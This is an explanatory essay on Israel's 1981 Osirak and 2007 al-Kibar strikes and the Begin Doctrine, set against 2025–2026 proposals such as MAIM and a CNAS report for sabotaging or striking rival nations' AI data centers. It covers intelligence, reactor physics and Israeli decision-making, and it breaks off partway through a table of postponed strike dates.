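# The Osirak and al-Kibar strikes and the Begin Doctrine as precedents for attacking AI data centers

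## What is the Begin Doctrine, and why is it cited about AI?

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a nuclear reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. They destroyed it before it started operating, and every aircraft returned to base. The United Nations Security Council condemned the attack unanimously, but no war followed.

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor at al-Kibar, in the desert of eastern Syria. According to *Israel's Begin Doctrine*, Talbot's 2023 article in a US Air Force journal, North Korea had supplied the reactor and Syria had not declared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Like Osirak, it had not run. Syria denied that the building was a reactor and did not retaliate. Foreign governments made almost no comment.

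Commentators treat the Osirak and al-Kibar strikes as applications of the Begin Doctrine, Israel's declared policy of not letting an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction. It is named after Menachem Begin, the prime minister who ordered the 1981 Osirak strike and announced the policy within days. Since 2025 some strategists, most of them American, have discussed sabotaging a rival country's artificial intelligence (AI) data centers, or even launching air strikes on them. They give a reason similar to Begin's, that a rival may soon finish something that nobody can take away from it afterwards. How far the Israeli cases can guide such a decision depends on what Israel knew, why it acted when it did, and what the attacks achieved.

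### Preventive and preemptive strikes

A preemptive strike answers an attack that the striking state believes to be imminent, while a preventive strike aims to stop a danger that the state expects later, perhaps years later. To preempt, a state has to read its enemy's present preparations correctly, but to prevent, it has to forecast the enemy's future capabilities and intentions, neither of which may be settled yet. Many international lawyers accept force against an imminent attack, but far fewer accept it against a distant one.

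Both Israeli strikes were preventive. Two days after the Osirak raid, Begin told a press conference that Saddam Hussein would have had three, four or five bombs within two to four years. Although that threat was years away, he called the raid "anticipatory self-defense at its best", which gave a preventive strike some of the legitimacy of preemption. Writers on AI also blur the distinction between prevention and preemption, as the reaction to one recent proposal shows.

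### What a reactor contributes to a bomb

A nuclear bomb needs a material whose atoms split in a very fast chain reaction. States have two practical ways of getting one.

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, which will not sustain such a reaction. On the enrichment route, a state raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that will, from less than one percent to about 90 percent, usually with fast-spinning centrifuges. This route does not require a reactor.

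The plutonium route does need a reactor, to supply neutrons. When uranium-235 atoms split inside a running core, they release neutrons, and uranium-238 atoms absorb some of them. After two radioactive decays, these atoms become plutonium-239, which also works in a bomb. Engineers then remove the irradiated uranium, dissolve it and chemically separate the plutonium, a process called reprocessing. Destroying the reactor stops plutonium production but leaves the enrichment route open.

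Osirak complicates this picture a little because it was a research reactor designed to run on highly enriched uranium, which could itself be used in a bomb. This is why the Israeli government could warn, in its statement after the raid, of bombs made "from enriched uranium or from plutonium" (English text in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Menachem Begin Administration*, 1981).

The same statement shows why fuel loading, when operators put nuclear fuel into the core, mattered to the timing of the strike. Fresh uranium fuel is only weakly radioactive. Once a reactor has run, its core contains intensely radioactive fragments of split atoms, and a bomb that breaks the core open can scatter them over the surrounding country. The government claimed to have learned that Osirak would start operating at the beginning of either July or September 1981. Once the reactor was running, it wrote, "no government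 of Israel could contemplate bombing the reactor", because the fallout over Baghdad would have hurt tens of thousands of residents.

No Iraqi attack was imminent in June 1981. Begin himself forecast that Iraq's nuclear bombs were years away. But by his government's account, Israel stood to lose within weeks the chance to strike with consequences it would accept. A closing window like this can make a preventive strike feel as urgent as a preemptive one, and it recurs in the arguments about AI.

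### The statement of June 1981

The doctrine is two sentences at the end of the statement. The government declared that "under no circumstances will we allow an enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction" against Israel's people, and promised to defend Israel's citizens "in time, and with all the means at our disposal".

On 15 June, Begin told the American television program *Face the Nation*, "This attack will be a precedent for every future government in Israel." He said every later prime minister would act the same way in similar circumstances.

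Israel had acted on the idea long before it had a name. In Operation Damocles, which began in 1962, Israeli intelligence threatened and attacked German scientists who were developing rockets for Egypt. In the mid-1970s, Yitzhak Rabin's government started secret and diplomatic operations against the Iraqi nuclear program. Begin inherited that campaign and added the air raid and the public promise.

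That promise may amount to a rule, or "Begin Doctrine" may be a label that people attach to separate decisions after the fact. Talbot, who teaches at the US Air Force Academy, treats it as a rule. In late 2023, he argued that Israel's covert campaign was failing to stop Iran's nuclear progress, that Israel might decide to attack the program at its source, and that the doctrine "necessitates" such an attack. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, which fits his reading.

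Other facts fit it less well. Begin could not legally bind his successors, and his government's statement left open the questions a rule would have to settle, such as how sure Israel must be, how far the enemy's program must have advanced, and whether Israel must respond by bombing. Syria spent decades building a large stock of chemical weapons, which also count as weapons of mass destruction, before agreeing to give them up in 2013. No Israeli government sent aircraft to stop that program as Begin had done at Osirak.

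Iran is a harder case for both readings. Its program suffered sabotage and killings for well over a decade before 2025. Talbot lists the Stuxnet computer worm, which came to light in 2010 after damaging about a thousand centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant, later explosions at the same plant, and the deaths of six nuclear scientists. He notes that the evidence of Israel's involvement is circumstantial. Someone who sees the doctrine as a rule can answer that "all the means at our disposal" includes sabotage, so Israel was following it all along. That answer is consistent, but a rule that sabotage, delay and bombing would all satisfy doesn't let an outsider predict which of them a government will choose.

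Even the wording has changed. Talbot quotes a version from a 2019 commentary, in which the doctrine applies to a "regional enemy committed to the destruction of the Jewish state". The 1981 statement does not require that the enemy be regional or committed to Israel's destruction. It therefore seems more accurate to regard the doctrine as a label for a series of separate decisions. The label still has political weight, because an Israeli prime minister who lets a hostile state's reactor start operating will have to explain not acting as Begin did.

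### From reactors to data centers

An AI data center is a building or campus that holds very large numbers of specialized chips, with the power supply and cooling they need. Developers use some of these sites for training runs, computations that often last weeks or months and adjust billions of numbers until an AI model performs well. The final numbers, called the model weights, are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and suitable chips can run the model without repeating the training. In the comparison with Osirak, the data center corresponds to the reactor, the training run to irradiation, and the weights to the plutonium.

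Strategists fear that the process will end in a system much stronger than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches humans at most mental tasks, while superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them at nearly all. People disagree about when either will arrive and exactly what would count, whereas by 1981 the physics of a working nuclear bomb had been public knowledge for decades.

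The best-known proposal for stopping a rival by force came in March 2025 from Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Oscar Delaney restates the reasoning in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. On this view, great powers will fear for their survival if a rival alone develops superintelligence, so they will stop that rival by force, with cyberattacks on its data centers or even physical strikes on the computing and energy infrastructure behind its training runs. If every government expects this response, none has much to gain from racing ahead.

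Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage, so they present MAIM first as a description of the situation the AI superpowers are already in, and second as a policy to strengthen. Their other two policies are to keep dangerous AI capabilities away from rogue actors and to use AI to build up a country's own economy and armed forces.

They arrange the hostile measures as an escalation ladder. A state starts with espionage, to learn what its rival is building. It can then move to covert sabotage, which degrades a project without revealing the attacker, and then to cyberattacks that the victim is bound to notice. The next step is kinetic attacks, which use physical force such as bombs or missiles. The three writers judge these "likely unnecessary", though they grant that some leaders may contemplate them. The final step is wider hostilities and threats against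 targets unrelated to AI.

A published escalation ladder is meant to deter, which the Osirak raid was not. Deterrence works only if the other side knows beforehand what will provoke an attack and can stop short of it. Israel declared its doctrine after the raid, too late for Iraq to adjust to it. The declaration could still have warned other countries, but it did not keep Syria from building a reactor in secret. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have also questioned whether governments could see one another's AI projects clearly enough for a threat like MAIM's to work.

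By the end of 2025, the idea was part of the ordinary policy debate. In a December commentary, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank that works on defense and China, described proposals about AGI ranging from a "Manhattan Project" to build it to a "policy of military preemption" to ensure nobody can. Under the usual definitions, that policy would be preventive rather than preemptive, because its aim is to keep anyone from ever building the capability.

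### The CNAS report of August 2026

The proposal that drew the most public attention also came from CNAS. Jacob Stokes, deputy director of its Indo-Pacific Security Program and a former national security official in the Obama administration, wrote *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), released on 27 August. Within ten days, news outlets in several countries ran headlines claiming he had called for air strikes on China. His report, his remarks at an event the week after its release and the press accounts of both differed from one another.

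In the executive summary, Stokes assumes that AGI exists or is about to, without judging whether or when it will emerge, and asks what would follow for the United States and China. He doubts that China is pursuing AGI as single-mindedly as Silicon Valley is, and describes its approach as "messy and still-developing". He also argues that building AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, because a government would still have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence, and might fail. His starting point is more cautious than that of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who argue that one state's sole possession of superintelligence would threaten every other state's survival.

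Stokes ends with nine recommendations, including opening diplomatic channels on AI with allies and China, and tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of the most advanced systems. The one relevant to attacks is for the US government to rehearse in a scenario exercise "when and how the United States might intervene" against a Chinese effort to build AGI. Another is for the government to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China builds AGI first. The executive summary contains no call for a strike.

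Press accounts quote more pointed sentences from the report. In Futurism, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Stokes, who suggests that if a "laggard state" tries to sabotage the leader's AGI systems through infiltration or cyberattack, this "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* attributes passages to him that list kinetic attacks last, as the "most dangerous" option and the one with the most risk of escalation. According to other coverage, he had in mind a situation in which the United States leads by some months but China might make a "surprise technological breakthrough". He argues that Washington should then consider extreme measures, including preventive strikes on data centers before China has AGI, and weigh the danger of a general war.

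Together, these passages list strikes among the options for the government to study and rank them as the riskiest. They do not recommend a strike, but they present a preventive attack on a nuclear-armed country as something officials should plan for in peacetime, and critics had reason to notice that.

According to press accounts, Stokes said at an online event on 3 September that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should begin to assess what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. He compared the task to an earlier generation's study of nuclear weapons, in which policymakers learned the science and worked "backwards" from it to policy. He also said the best outcome of the coming talks between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping on AI would be for both sides to find them constructive. The day before, his institution had presented the report in its newsletter,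 CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), as a study of the choices and risks facing both countries.

### How the press and others reacted

Much of the coverage was secondhand, and the meaning changed as outlets repeated it. Wilkins and TechRadar both credit the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, and quote the same words from Stokes, "try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems". Wilkins writes that the United States "could" do this and TechRadar that it "should", but neither verb is part of the quotation. Both also report that Stokes assumes AGI is inevitable, which the executive summary contradicts. The strongest reading then entered an official database, the monitor of AI incidents and hazards run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization. The entry, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), has an AI-generated summary and a notice that it does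 not represent the OECD's official views.

Global Times, a newspaper controlled by the Chinese Communist Party, responded that talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure was "indistinguishable from terrorism". It noted that Kurt Campbell, later a senior White House official for the region, had helped found CNAS, and warned that the report's ideas might reach official policy the same way. It also reported that the study floated a "preemptive strike". The difference between "preemptive" and "preventive" matters because a government would expect a preemptive strike only when it was about to attack, whereas a preventive strike could come at any stage of its research.

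American critics also objected. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called it "the height of recklessness" to strike data centers for what they might or might not do in the future, and warned of a shooting war between two nuclear powers. TechRadar asked whether China would be justified in bombing American data centers if China's possible misuse of AGI justified bombing Chinese ones. The same question applies to the Begin Doctrine. Begin spoke of a precedent for future Israeli governments, but he could not stop other governments from using it.

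In March 2026, Iran struck Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Because those attacks took place during open hostilities, they are not a precedent for a peacetime strike to stop a training run.

### Do the proposals cite the Israeli strikes?

Neither of the two main proposals relies on Osirak or al-Kibar. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base theirs on Cold War deterrence, and their parallel for covert sabotage is Stuxnet, an operation against a nuclear program. Stokes does not name either reactor in the executive summary or introduction of *Superpowers and AGI*, or in the sentences that Wilkins and TechRadar quote. His comparison at the event was with nuclear weapons in general.

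The link to the Begin Doctrine is the shared reasoning. In both the Israeli government's 1981 statement and the scenario of a Chinese breakthrough, a state believes that a rival is about to finish something decisive at a place aircraft can reach, and that waiting will make the danger harder or impossible to remove. Israeli leaders twice had to answer the question Stokes raises about what intelligence would justify acting, each time for a reactor whose possible plutonium output physicists could at least estimate.

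## What did Israel know about the Osirak reactor?

A government worried about a rival's reactor has to establish whether it exists, whether it could produce material for a bomb, and whether the rival intends to use it for that. Osirak's existence was public, and experts could debate its capacity using physics calculations. Israel had to infer Iraq's intentions, mostly from what Iraq had bought and what it had refused to buy.

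### A reactor that nobody hid

France and Iraq signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in November 1975. The French government kept the details secret, but they reached the press within months. Iraq had also ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, meaning IAEA inspections and accounting of nuclear material. Osirak's existence was therefore public, and Israel only had to follow its construction.

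Rafael Ofek, a former analyst in Israeli intelligence, describes how Israel gathered intelligence on the reactor in Israel Defense's *Operation Opera*. Nahum Admoni, then deputy head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, led a group called New Era, which also included military intelligence officers and scientists from Israel's atomic energy commission. By mid-1977 the group had a plan of the site and images of the earthworks. The army's signals intelligence unit intercepted so many telexes and telephone calls between Paris and Baghdad that the services had to gather their French speakers to transcribe them. Ofek writes that when a telegram in early 1980 reported that workers had lost a welding machine in the reactor building, the Israeli analysts knew which room it was in.

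This coverage was good enough for Israel to judge how far the work had got and roughly when the reactor would start, but Iraq's plans for the reactor were harder to judge. Ofek says the services also gathered evidence of a military purpose, but he describes only equipment, fuel and purchases that also had civilian uses, and mentions no intercepted order to build a bomb.

### The reactor and its fuel

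Osirak was Iraq's second choice. In late 1974 Iraq asked for a graphite reactor fuelled with natural uranium, a type that France had used to make plutonium for its own weapons. France refused and offered a copy of Osiris, a research reactor at Saclay, near Paris. The name Osirak combines Osiris and Iraq. The Iraqis called the reactor Tammuz 1, and gave the name Tammuz 2 to a much smaller training reactor in the same building.

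Osiris was a materials-testing reactor. Its operators exposed samples of fuel and metal to intense neutron radiation to learn how they would hold up in a power station. The core sat in an open pool of water that cooled it and shielded the staff. The reactor's thermal power, the rate at which the core gives off heat, was 40 megawatts (MW), and the design allowed for 70.

Herbert Kouts, who headed the nuclear energy department at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, thought the Osirak reactor was probably well beyond what Iraq's level of technology required. He added that governments do buy such "white elephants" for show, as they do national airlines. His testimony appears in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Israeli Air Strike* (1981), the record of hearings that began 11 days after the raid.

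The reactor's fuel caused as much concern as its size. A core held about 13 kg of uranium enriched to 93 percent uranium-235, which is bomb grade. Iraq could have taken this fuel for a bomb or used the core's neutrons to make plutonium.

Iraq did not yet have enough reactor fuel to make a bomb from it. France had contracted to supply about 72 kg in six shipments and had delivered one, of about 12.5 kg. The IAEA counts 25 kg of highly enriched uranium as a "significant quantity", meaning an amount from which a state could make a nuclear explosive after processing losses. Gruemm, the agency's head of safeguards, concluded in *Safeguards and Tamuz* that diverting the fuel then in Iraq could not have led to a bomb. Ofek calls a similar amount "close to" what a weapon requires. Gruemm and Ofek differ partly because the amount needed depends on the bomb's design, and a skilled team can manage with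 less material than a beginner.

More shipments would have increased Iraq's fuel supply, but France reportedly planned to limit Iraq to two loads, about 24 kg, at any time. Removing that much fuel would also have stopped the reactor while French engineers were present.

In 1977 France offered Iraq Caramel, a substitute fuel enriched to only 7.5 percent and useless in a bomb, and Iraq turned it down. Israeli officials later cited Iraq's insistence on weapons-grade uranium as the main evidence of its intentions, but Ofek's own account weakens that inference. He writes that Caramel was still a few years from completion, and that by then Iraq would already have had the reactors and their original fuel, which gave it a reason to refuse that had nothing to do with weapons. He also notes that changing the fuel would have left the plutonium route to a bomb open.

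### How much plutonium could it make?

Highly enriched fuel contains very little uranium-238, so Osirak's own fuel would have produced almost no plutonium. To make more, Iraq would have had to put natural uranium among and around the fuel elements, remove it after some weeks and reprocess it.

A simple product gives a first estimate of a reactor's output:

plutonium in grams = thermal power in MW × days at full power × grams of plutonium per megawatt-day

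A megawatt-day is the heat that a 1 MW reactor gives off in a day. Engineers commonly estimate that a reactor fuelled with natural uranium produces about 1 gram of plutonium per megawatt-day. At that rate, Osirak would produce 40 × 300 × 1 = 12,000 grams, or 12 kg, of plutonium a year if it ran at 40 MW for 300 days.

That is an upper limit for Osirak. Producing one megawatt-day of heat requires splitting roughly 1 gram of uranium. Each atom that splits releases two or three neutrons, one of which has to split another atom to keep the reaction going. In a natural-uranium reactor, uranium-238 is spread throughout the fuel and absorbs a large share of the remaining neutrons. In Osirak, it would have been present only in the added elements, and the water and structure would have absorbed many of the neutrons instead.

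Warren Donnelly, an analyst at the US Congressional Research Service, assumed that the added uranium would absorb one neutron for every two atoms split. That works out at about half a gram of plutonium per megawatt-day. The formula then gives about 6 kg a year at 40 MW and a little over 10 kg at 70 MW.

The estimates published in 1981 vary widely, mainly because they were based on different assumptions about how Iraq would run the reactor. The highest came from Roger Richter, an IAEA inspector who resigned that June to testify before the Senate.

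| Who made the estimate | Assumed operation | Plutonium per year |
|---|---|---|
| Donnelly | Ordinary research | 1 kg at most |
| US State Department | 300 days, with uranium in and around the core | 5–10 kg |
| Donnelly | Plutonium production only | 6–10 kg, with 20 kg an unlikely maximum |
| Gruemm | Best possible arrangement for plutonium | About 8–16 kg |
| Richter | Secret production between inspections | Up to 17–24 kg |

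For comparison, the IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as a significant quantity. Donnelly used 5 kg for a sophisticated bomb and 15 kg for a simpler one.

Richter did not explain how he calculated his range. The 1-gram rule gives 21 kg for 300 days at 70 MW, close to the middle of that range, so he may have applied a figure for natural-uranium reactors to Osirak, which it does not fit. Most of the other estimates for a reactor devoted to making plutonium are between 5 and 16 kg a year, enough for roughly one bomb, perhaps two.

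Richard Wilson, a Harvard physicist who examined the damaged reactor in December 1982, disagreed with all of this. He said in 2003 that collecting enough plutonium for a weapon at Osirak would have taken "decades, not years", and later that the French engineer Yves Girard had deliberately made the design unsuitable for bombs. Donnelly's estimate of 1 kg a year under ordinary research gives a similar answer of 10 to 30 years. But Israel feared that Iraq would stop using the reactor for ordinary research. The State Department found that scenario hard to believe, but still allowed that Iraq could then make 5 to 10 kg a year. Wilson's estimate therefore applies to Osirak as France meant Iraq to use it, and is a poor guide to the most plutonium the reactor could have made.

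Iraq's fuel supply limited plutonium production more than the reactor's physics did. To run the reactor hard all year, Iraq would have needed several fresh cores, and Kouts put the requirement at 100 to 200 kg of enriched uranium. Donnelly assumed that operators would replace fuel after about 30 percent of it had split. On his assumptions, the entire 72 kg in the French contract would have yielded about 11 kg of plutonium. France could also have stopped deliveries as soon as it saw Iraq using fuel at that rate.

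Iraq would have had to make its own uranium elements as well, between 150 and 200 a year by the State Department's estimate, containing 5 to 7 tonnes of uranium. For raw material, it had some 100 tons of yellowcake, a uranium concentrate, which Richter pointed out to the senators. That would have lasted for more than ten years of such production. When the committee's chairman asked why Iraq might want that much, Kouts said he could not think of a reason.

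For reprocessing, Iraq had bought hot cells from Italy, which are shielded rooms where technicians handle radioactive material by remote control. According to Time's *Could Iraq Have Cheated?*, the head of Italy's nuclear commission said it was "absolutely impossible" to make plutonium for bombs with what Italy was supplying. His French counterpart, Michel Pecqueur, conceded that Iraq could obtain a significant quantity by irradiating uranium in the reactor and extracting the plutonium in the Italian laboratory, though he thought Iraqi technicians would find it difficult. Both men were defending sales their countries had made, so Pecqueur's concession is more believable than the Italian denial.

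Two American specialists fairly described to the committee how Osirak compared with other reactors. Robert Selden, of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, said many others were far better at making plutonium. Kouts said he would not choose Osirak for a secret program, because buying enriched uranium attracts attention. But he said that for a buyer who had to settle for a reactor of this kind, it was "a pretty good one to choose".

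### What inspectors and French staff could have noticed

Richter had worked for two years in the IAEA section that covered Iraq. In 1980 he warned the US mission to the agency that Iraq was working toward nuclear weapons. A State Department spokesman later admitted that officials had received and read the warning, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency dispatch *Likelihood Emerges State Dept. May Never Report on Review of U.S. Arms*.

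On 19 June 1981 Richter asked the senators to imagine themselves as inspectors on their way to Baghdad. They would have to be nationals of a country Iraq accepted, which since 1976 had in practice meant the Soviet Union or Hungary. They would give several weeks' notice and visit about three times a year. They would count the French fuel elements and check that they were genuine. They would have no right to enter the hot cells unless Iraq had declared nuclear material there, and the yellowcake was not yet subject to safeguards. Richter argued that between visits Iraq could irradiate undeclared uranium, remove it within days with no cameras to record the change, and show the next inspectors a normal core.

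Senator Alan Cranston, who had brought Richter to the committee, used internal IAEA papers to make the same case. He claimed there was a "significant possibility, indeed probability" that inspectors could not have detected the plutonium production, according to JTA's *Cranston Presents IAEA Documents Showing Iraq Could Have Produced up to Three*. The State Department replied that the papers contained the preliminary views of a few individuals.

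The agency's defenders replied that Richter had never inspected the reactor, and Gruemm noted that Richter had never been in Iraq. In a written response that the IAEA checked, the US government pointed out that the safeguards agreement allowed up to 50 man-days of inspection a year at each French reactor, including unannounced visits. Inspections had been infrequent because Iraq held less than a bomb's worth of fuel and the reactor had never run. Gruemm wrote that the agency intended to inspect every two weeks after more fuel arrived, and later to install tamper-proof cameras. The hot cells would have come under safeguards as soon as they contained nuclear material.

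Gruemm also thought the cheating would have been easy to notice. To reach the highest output, Iraq would have had to put 15 to 20 uranium elements into the core, surround the core with more, and possibly add cooling equipment, all in an open pool where an inspector could look down and see them. Kouts argued that the added uranium might give off a tenth as much heat as the core, and that a system to remove this heat would be very difficult to hide. Moving the irradiated elements would have required heavy shielded containers.

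In this exchange, the IAEA's case was stronger on what it would have been able to detect than on what it was already doing. The US response agreed with Richter that counting fuel elements was not enough to detect secret plutonium production at a running reactor. The additional measures needed to detect it were still under negotiation when Israel attacked. Iraq had said it would accept any arrangement that did not single it out, but none was yet in force.

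Gruemm was not a neutral witness either. After the raid, IAEA officials ran a campaign to answer Israel's and protect their own credibility, according to an archivist's note to the IAEA director general's statement, *Attack on the Iraqi Nuclear Research Centre, 7 June 1981* (1981).

French staff were probably a stronger check than the inspectors, because they would have been there every day. After the raid, the French government disclosed a secret agreement with Iraq to keep French personnel at the reactor until 1989. Pecqueur said their presence made it impossible for Iraq to stockpile bomb material, and that France would cut off the fuel if Iraq tried. Richter had no good answer to this, and told the senators that he did not know which parts of the site the French technicians would be able to enter.

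Another Israeli objection applied even if Iraq never cheated in secret. Yuval Ne'eman, an Israeli physicist whom Gruemm quotes, thought the safeguards "good and reasonable" as long as a country respected them, but a member could leave the NPT on three months' notice. Iraq might have run the reactor legally for years, gathering trained staff and some enriched fuel, and then expelled the inspectors. Gruemm accepted that this objection had force. He wrote that detection deters only if the cheat expects punishment, and he asked whether the UN Security Council's penalties were as dependable as the agency's inspections.

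### Israeli estimates and the dissent

Israel's experts disagreed about how long Iraq would need to produce the material for a weapon. Yehoshua Saguy, the head of military intelligence, thought it would take five to ten years, and he wanted the government to keep looking for a way to stop the project without an attack. Begin based his decision on a worst case of one to two years.

The American testimony indicates how soon Iraq could have had a bomb in that worst case. Kouts allowed about a year to make enough plutonium for one device, perhaps another year to turn it into usable form, and an unknown time to build the weapon. Donnelly thought a single sophisticated bomb was possible "within two years", but only if the design was finished beforehand, the reprocessing worked, and neither inspectors nor French staff noticed anything, a combination he considered unlikely. Begin's estimate was close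 to the shortest time physically possible, while Saguy's allowed for the failures and delays that most nuclear programs have.

Saguy thought the reactor was dangerous, and when Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, he publicly urged the Iranians to bomb it. He disagreed with Begin about how much time Israel had and whether the Israeli air force should carry out the attack.

Accounts differ on the position of Yitzhak Hofi, the Mossad's director. According to Ronen Bergman, an Israeli journalist who has written a history of the country's assassinations, Hofi told Begin in October 1980 that sabotage and killings could not stop the project and that only an air strike would. Rodger Claire, in his book on the raid, describes Hofi and Saguy pressing Begin to call off the strike at a time when the immediate danger had receded. Both accounts may be right, because Hofi could have believed that only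 bombing would work but that it was not yet necessary.

Yigael Yadin, the deputy prime minister, opposed the strike, as did Moshe Dayan, the former foreign minister, and Ezer Weizman, the defense minister until May 1980. Opponents objected mainly on political grounds, fearing that the raid would wreck the new peace with Egypt, alarm other Arab states and damage relations with France. Karl Mueller, a political scientist who has studied preventive attacks, concludes that the two camps in the government differed chiefly over these risks, so Yadin's opposition should not be read as doubt about the danger. Saguy, however, clearly disputed the timetable on which Begin acted.

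### Begin's claims after the raid

Some of what Begin told the public was false. He said that Iraq planned to make bombs in a secret chamber 40 metres beneath the reactor, hidden from inspectors. The stated depth soon changed to 4 metres. Gruemm identified the room as the vault for the machinery that moves the control rods, under a thick concrete slab and a steel plate, and said that nobody could produce plutonium there. Richter knew of no secret room. He and Kouts both guessed that Begin meant a tunnel between the two reactors. Kouts added that the space under a reactor would be an unlikely place for a bomb factory.

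Begin's forecast of three to five bombs within two to four years is not much more plausible. At 10 kg a year, the top of the State Department's range, four years of production would give enough plutonium for five bombs of 8 kg each. But on Donnelly's assumptions, even three such bombs would have required about 160 kg of fuel, more than twice what France had agreed to supply. Iraq would have needed more fuel from France, which could see where the fuel was going.

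The government's warning about fallout also went beyond the evidence. Donnelly examined what would happen if conventional bombs hit the reactor after it had started, and judged lethal radiation doses in Baghdad most unlikely. His calculation has a serious flaw, because he treated a gram of fission products as no more radioactive than a gram of radium, when fresh fission products are far more radioactive. He argued more convincingly that ordinary explosives would not have produced enough heat to vaporize the core and lift it high enough to drift over the city, so most of the debris would have landed near the reactor. People working at the site would have been in danger, and he did not rule out some later cancers elsewhere.

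These errors show that the government presented its upper estimates as expectations, and that at least one striking detail was made public before anyone had checked it. They don't show that Osirak was safe.

### What Iraq intended

Three experts gave the senators different answers about what Iraq intended to do with the reactor. Richter implied that Iraq wanted weapons, citing the saying about a bird that walks and quacks like a duck. Selden said he did not know. Kouts suspected that some Iraqi factions, perhaps including the ruling one, wanted to use the reactor to make weapons, while others wanted a research tool or a national showpiece.

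Iraqis who later spoke about the program disagree about whether it was meant to produce weapons before the raid. Khidir Hamza, a nuclear scientist who defected in the 1990s, said that he and colleagues had planned from the early 1970s to use a foreign reactor to start a weapons effort. Jafar Dhia Jafar, who led Iraq's secret enrichment work after the raid, has maintained that there was no weapons program before it. Both had personal reasons to give the accounts they did, since Hamza was a defector seeking American support and Jafar was defending his own career.

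Historians with access to more Iraqi sources take a position between these two views. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq was drifting toward the ability to build a bomb but had no organized program to build one. Hal Brands and David Palkki, working from captured Iraqi records, found that Saddam Hussein told audiences in the late 1970s that Arab nuclear weapons would deter Israel from using its own, allowing a long conventional war against it. Begin was right that Saddam wanted the bomb and thought about it in connection with Israel, but no Iraqi document or witness has yet shown that by June 1981 Saddam had ordered anyone to make one at Osirak.

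## Why did Israel strike Osirak in June 1981?

Israel bombed Osirak in June 1981 because its leaders expected the reactor to start within weeks, though they had no new proof that Iraq was building a bomb. The government had approved an attack the previous October, and five planned dates had since passed without a strike. Israel was also three weeks from an election, and Begin's opponents accused him of bombing the reactor to win it.

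### Diplomacy and sabotage

Israel first appealed to France and Italy to stop supplying Iraq, but both wanted Iraqi oil, and France also hoped to sell Iraq weapons. Israeli officers began tentative planning for an attack in 1978, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Strike at Osirak* (2012). In April 1979 saboteurs in France destroyed two reactor cores about to leave for Iraq, which delayed the project by about six months. In Paris in June 1980, someone killed Yahya el-Mashad, an Egyptian scientist who worked for the Iraqi program.

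The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, treats Israel as responsible for both the sabotage and the killing in an introduction that Shafaq News reprinted as *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021). Air & Space Forces Magazine reports only that many people blamed the Mossad for the sabotage. Deliveries continued anyway, and the first French uranium reached Iraq that summer.

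On 17 July 1980 Begin, who was recovering at home after a hospital stay, asked to see Samuel Lewis, the American ambassador. He spent the whole meeting on the Iraqi program and gave Lewis an emotional message asking President Jimmy Carter to stop further uranium shipments before it was "too late". Lewis (1981) gives this account in *Israeli Strike on Iraqi Nuclear Facility*, a secret cable he wrote to Washington two days after the raid. Carter's officials took five weeks to produce a reassuring reply. When Lewis delivered it and promised strong diplomatic efforts in Paris and Rome, Begin answered, "Israel does not intend to rely on promises."

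French officials told the Americans that France had secretly taken technical precautions, such as irradiating the enriched fuel in advance, which would have made the fuel much harder to take for a bomb. The National Security Archive thinks this would have worked, but could not establish whether France told Israel. If it did not, Begin decided to strike without knowing one of the better reasons to wait. But by the end of 1980, American intelligence also believed that Iraq might already have received some plutonium from Italy.

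### The Iranian raid and the October decision

Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980. On 29 September the American embassy in Tel Aviv reported hints that Israel was tempted to bomb the reactor under cover of the war. The next day two Iranian aircraft attacked it. They did little damage, but the French and Italian technicians left the site for several months. On 5 October Begin told Samuel Lewis, the American ambassador, without being asked, that Israel was not responsible for the attack.

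Lewis was later convinced that Israel had planned its own strike and shelved it when the Iranians attacked first, but this was an inference. Israel may have had a plan ready by then, but its ministers did not approve an attack until October.

Begin put the question to a committee of ministers. The meetings were held partly because of an intelligence report that Iraq might be able to start making two or three small bombs within a year, according to *Attack*, Time's cover story on the raid. Interior minister Yosef Burg and education minister Zevulun Hammer joined Yadin in opposing the plan, fearing that it would damage relations with the United States. Agriculture minister Ariel Sharon and foreign minister Yitzhak Shamir supported Begin, who won approval and took personal control of the operation.

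The argument over the strike continued after its approval. Zeev Raz, the pilot who led the raid, recalled in The Jerusalem Post's *Osirak raid leader's top fear* that Begin wanted his cabinet united before he acted.

### The postponed dates

*Time* lists five dates for the attack, including the day it took place. The Times of Israel's *40 years after Iraq reactor raid, IDF reveals Ilan Ramon's fears* (2021) reports another, 31 May, from Israeli military documents.

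| Planned date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 1980 | Begin canceled because of the Iran–Iraq fighting. The technicians had left, and Israel assumed that work would stop indefinitely. |
| February 1981 | Begin canceled after Yadin repeated his objections. |
| March 1981 | Begin canceled for reasons he did not disclose. |
| 10 May 1981 | Begin postponed after a letter from Shimon Peres, the leader of the opposition Labor Party. |
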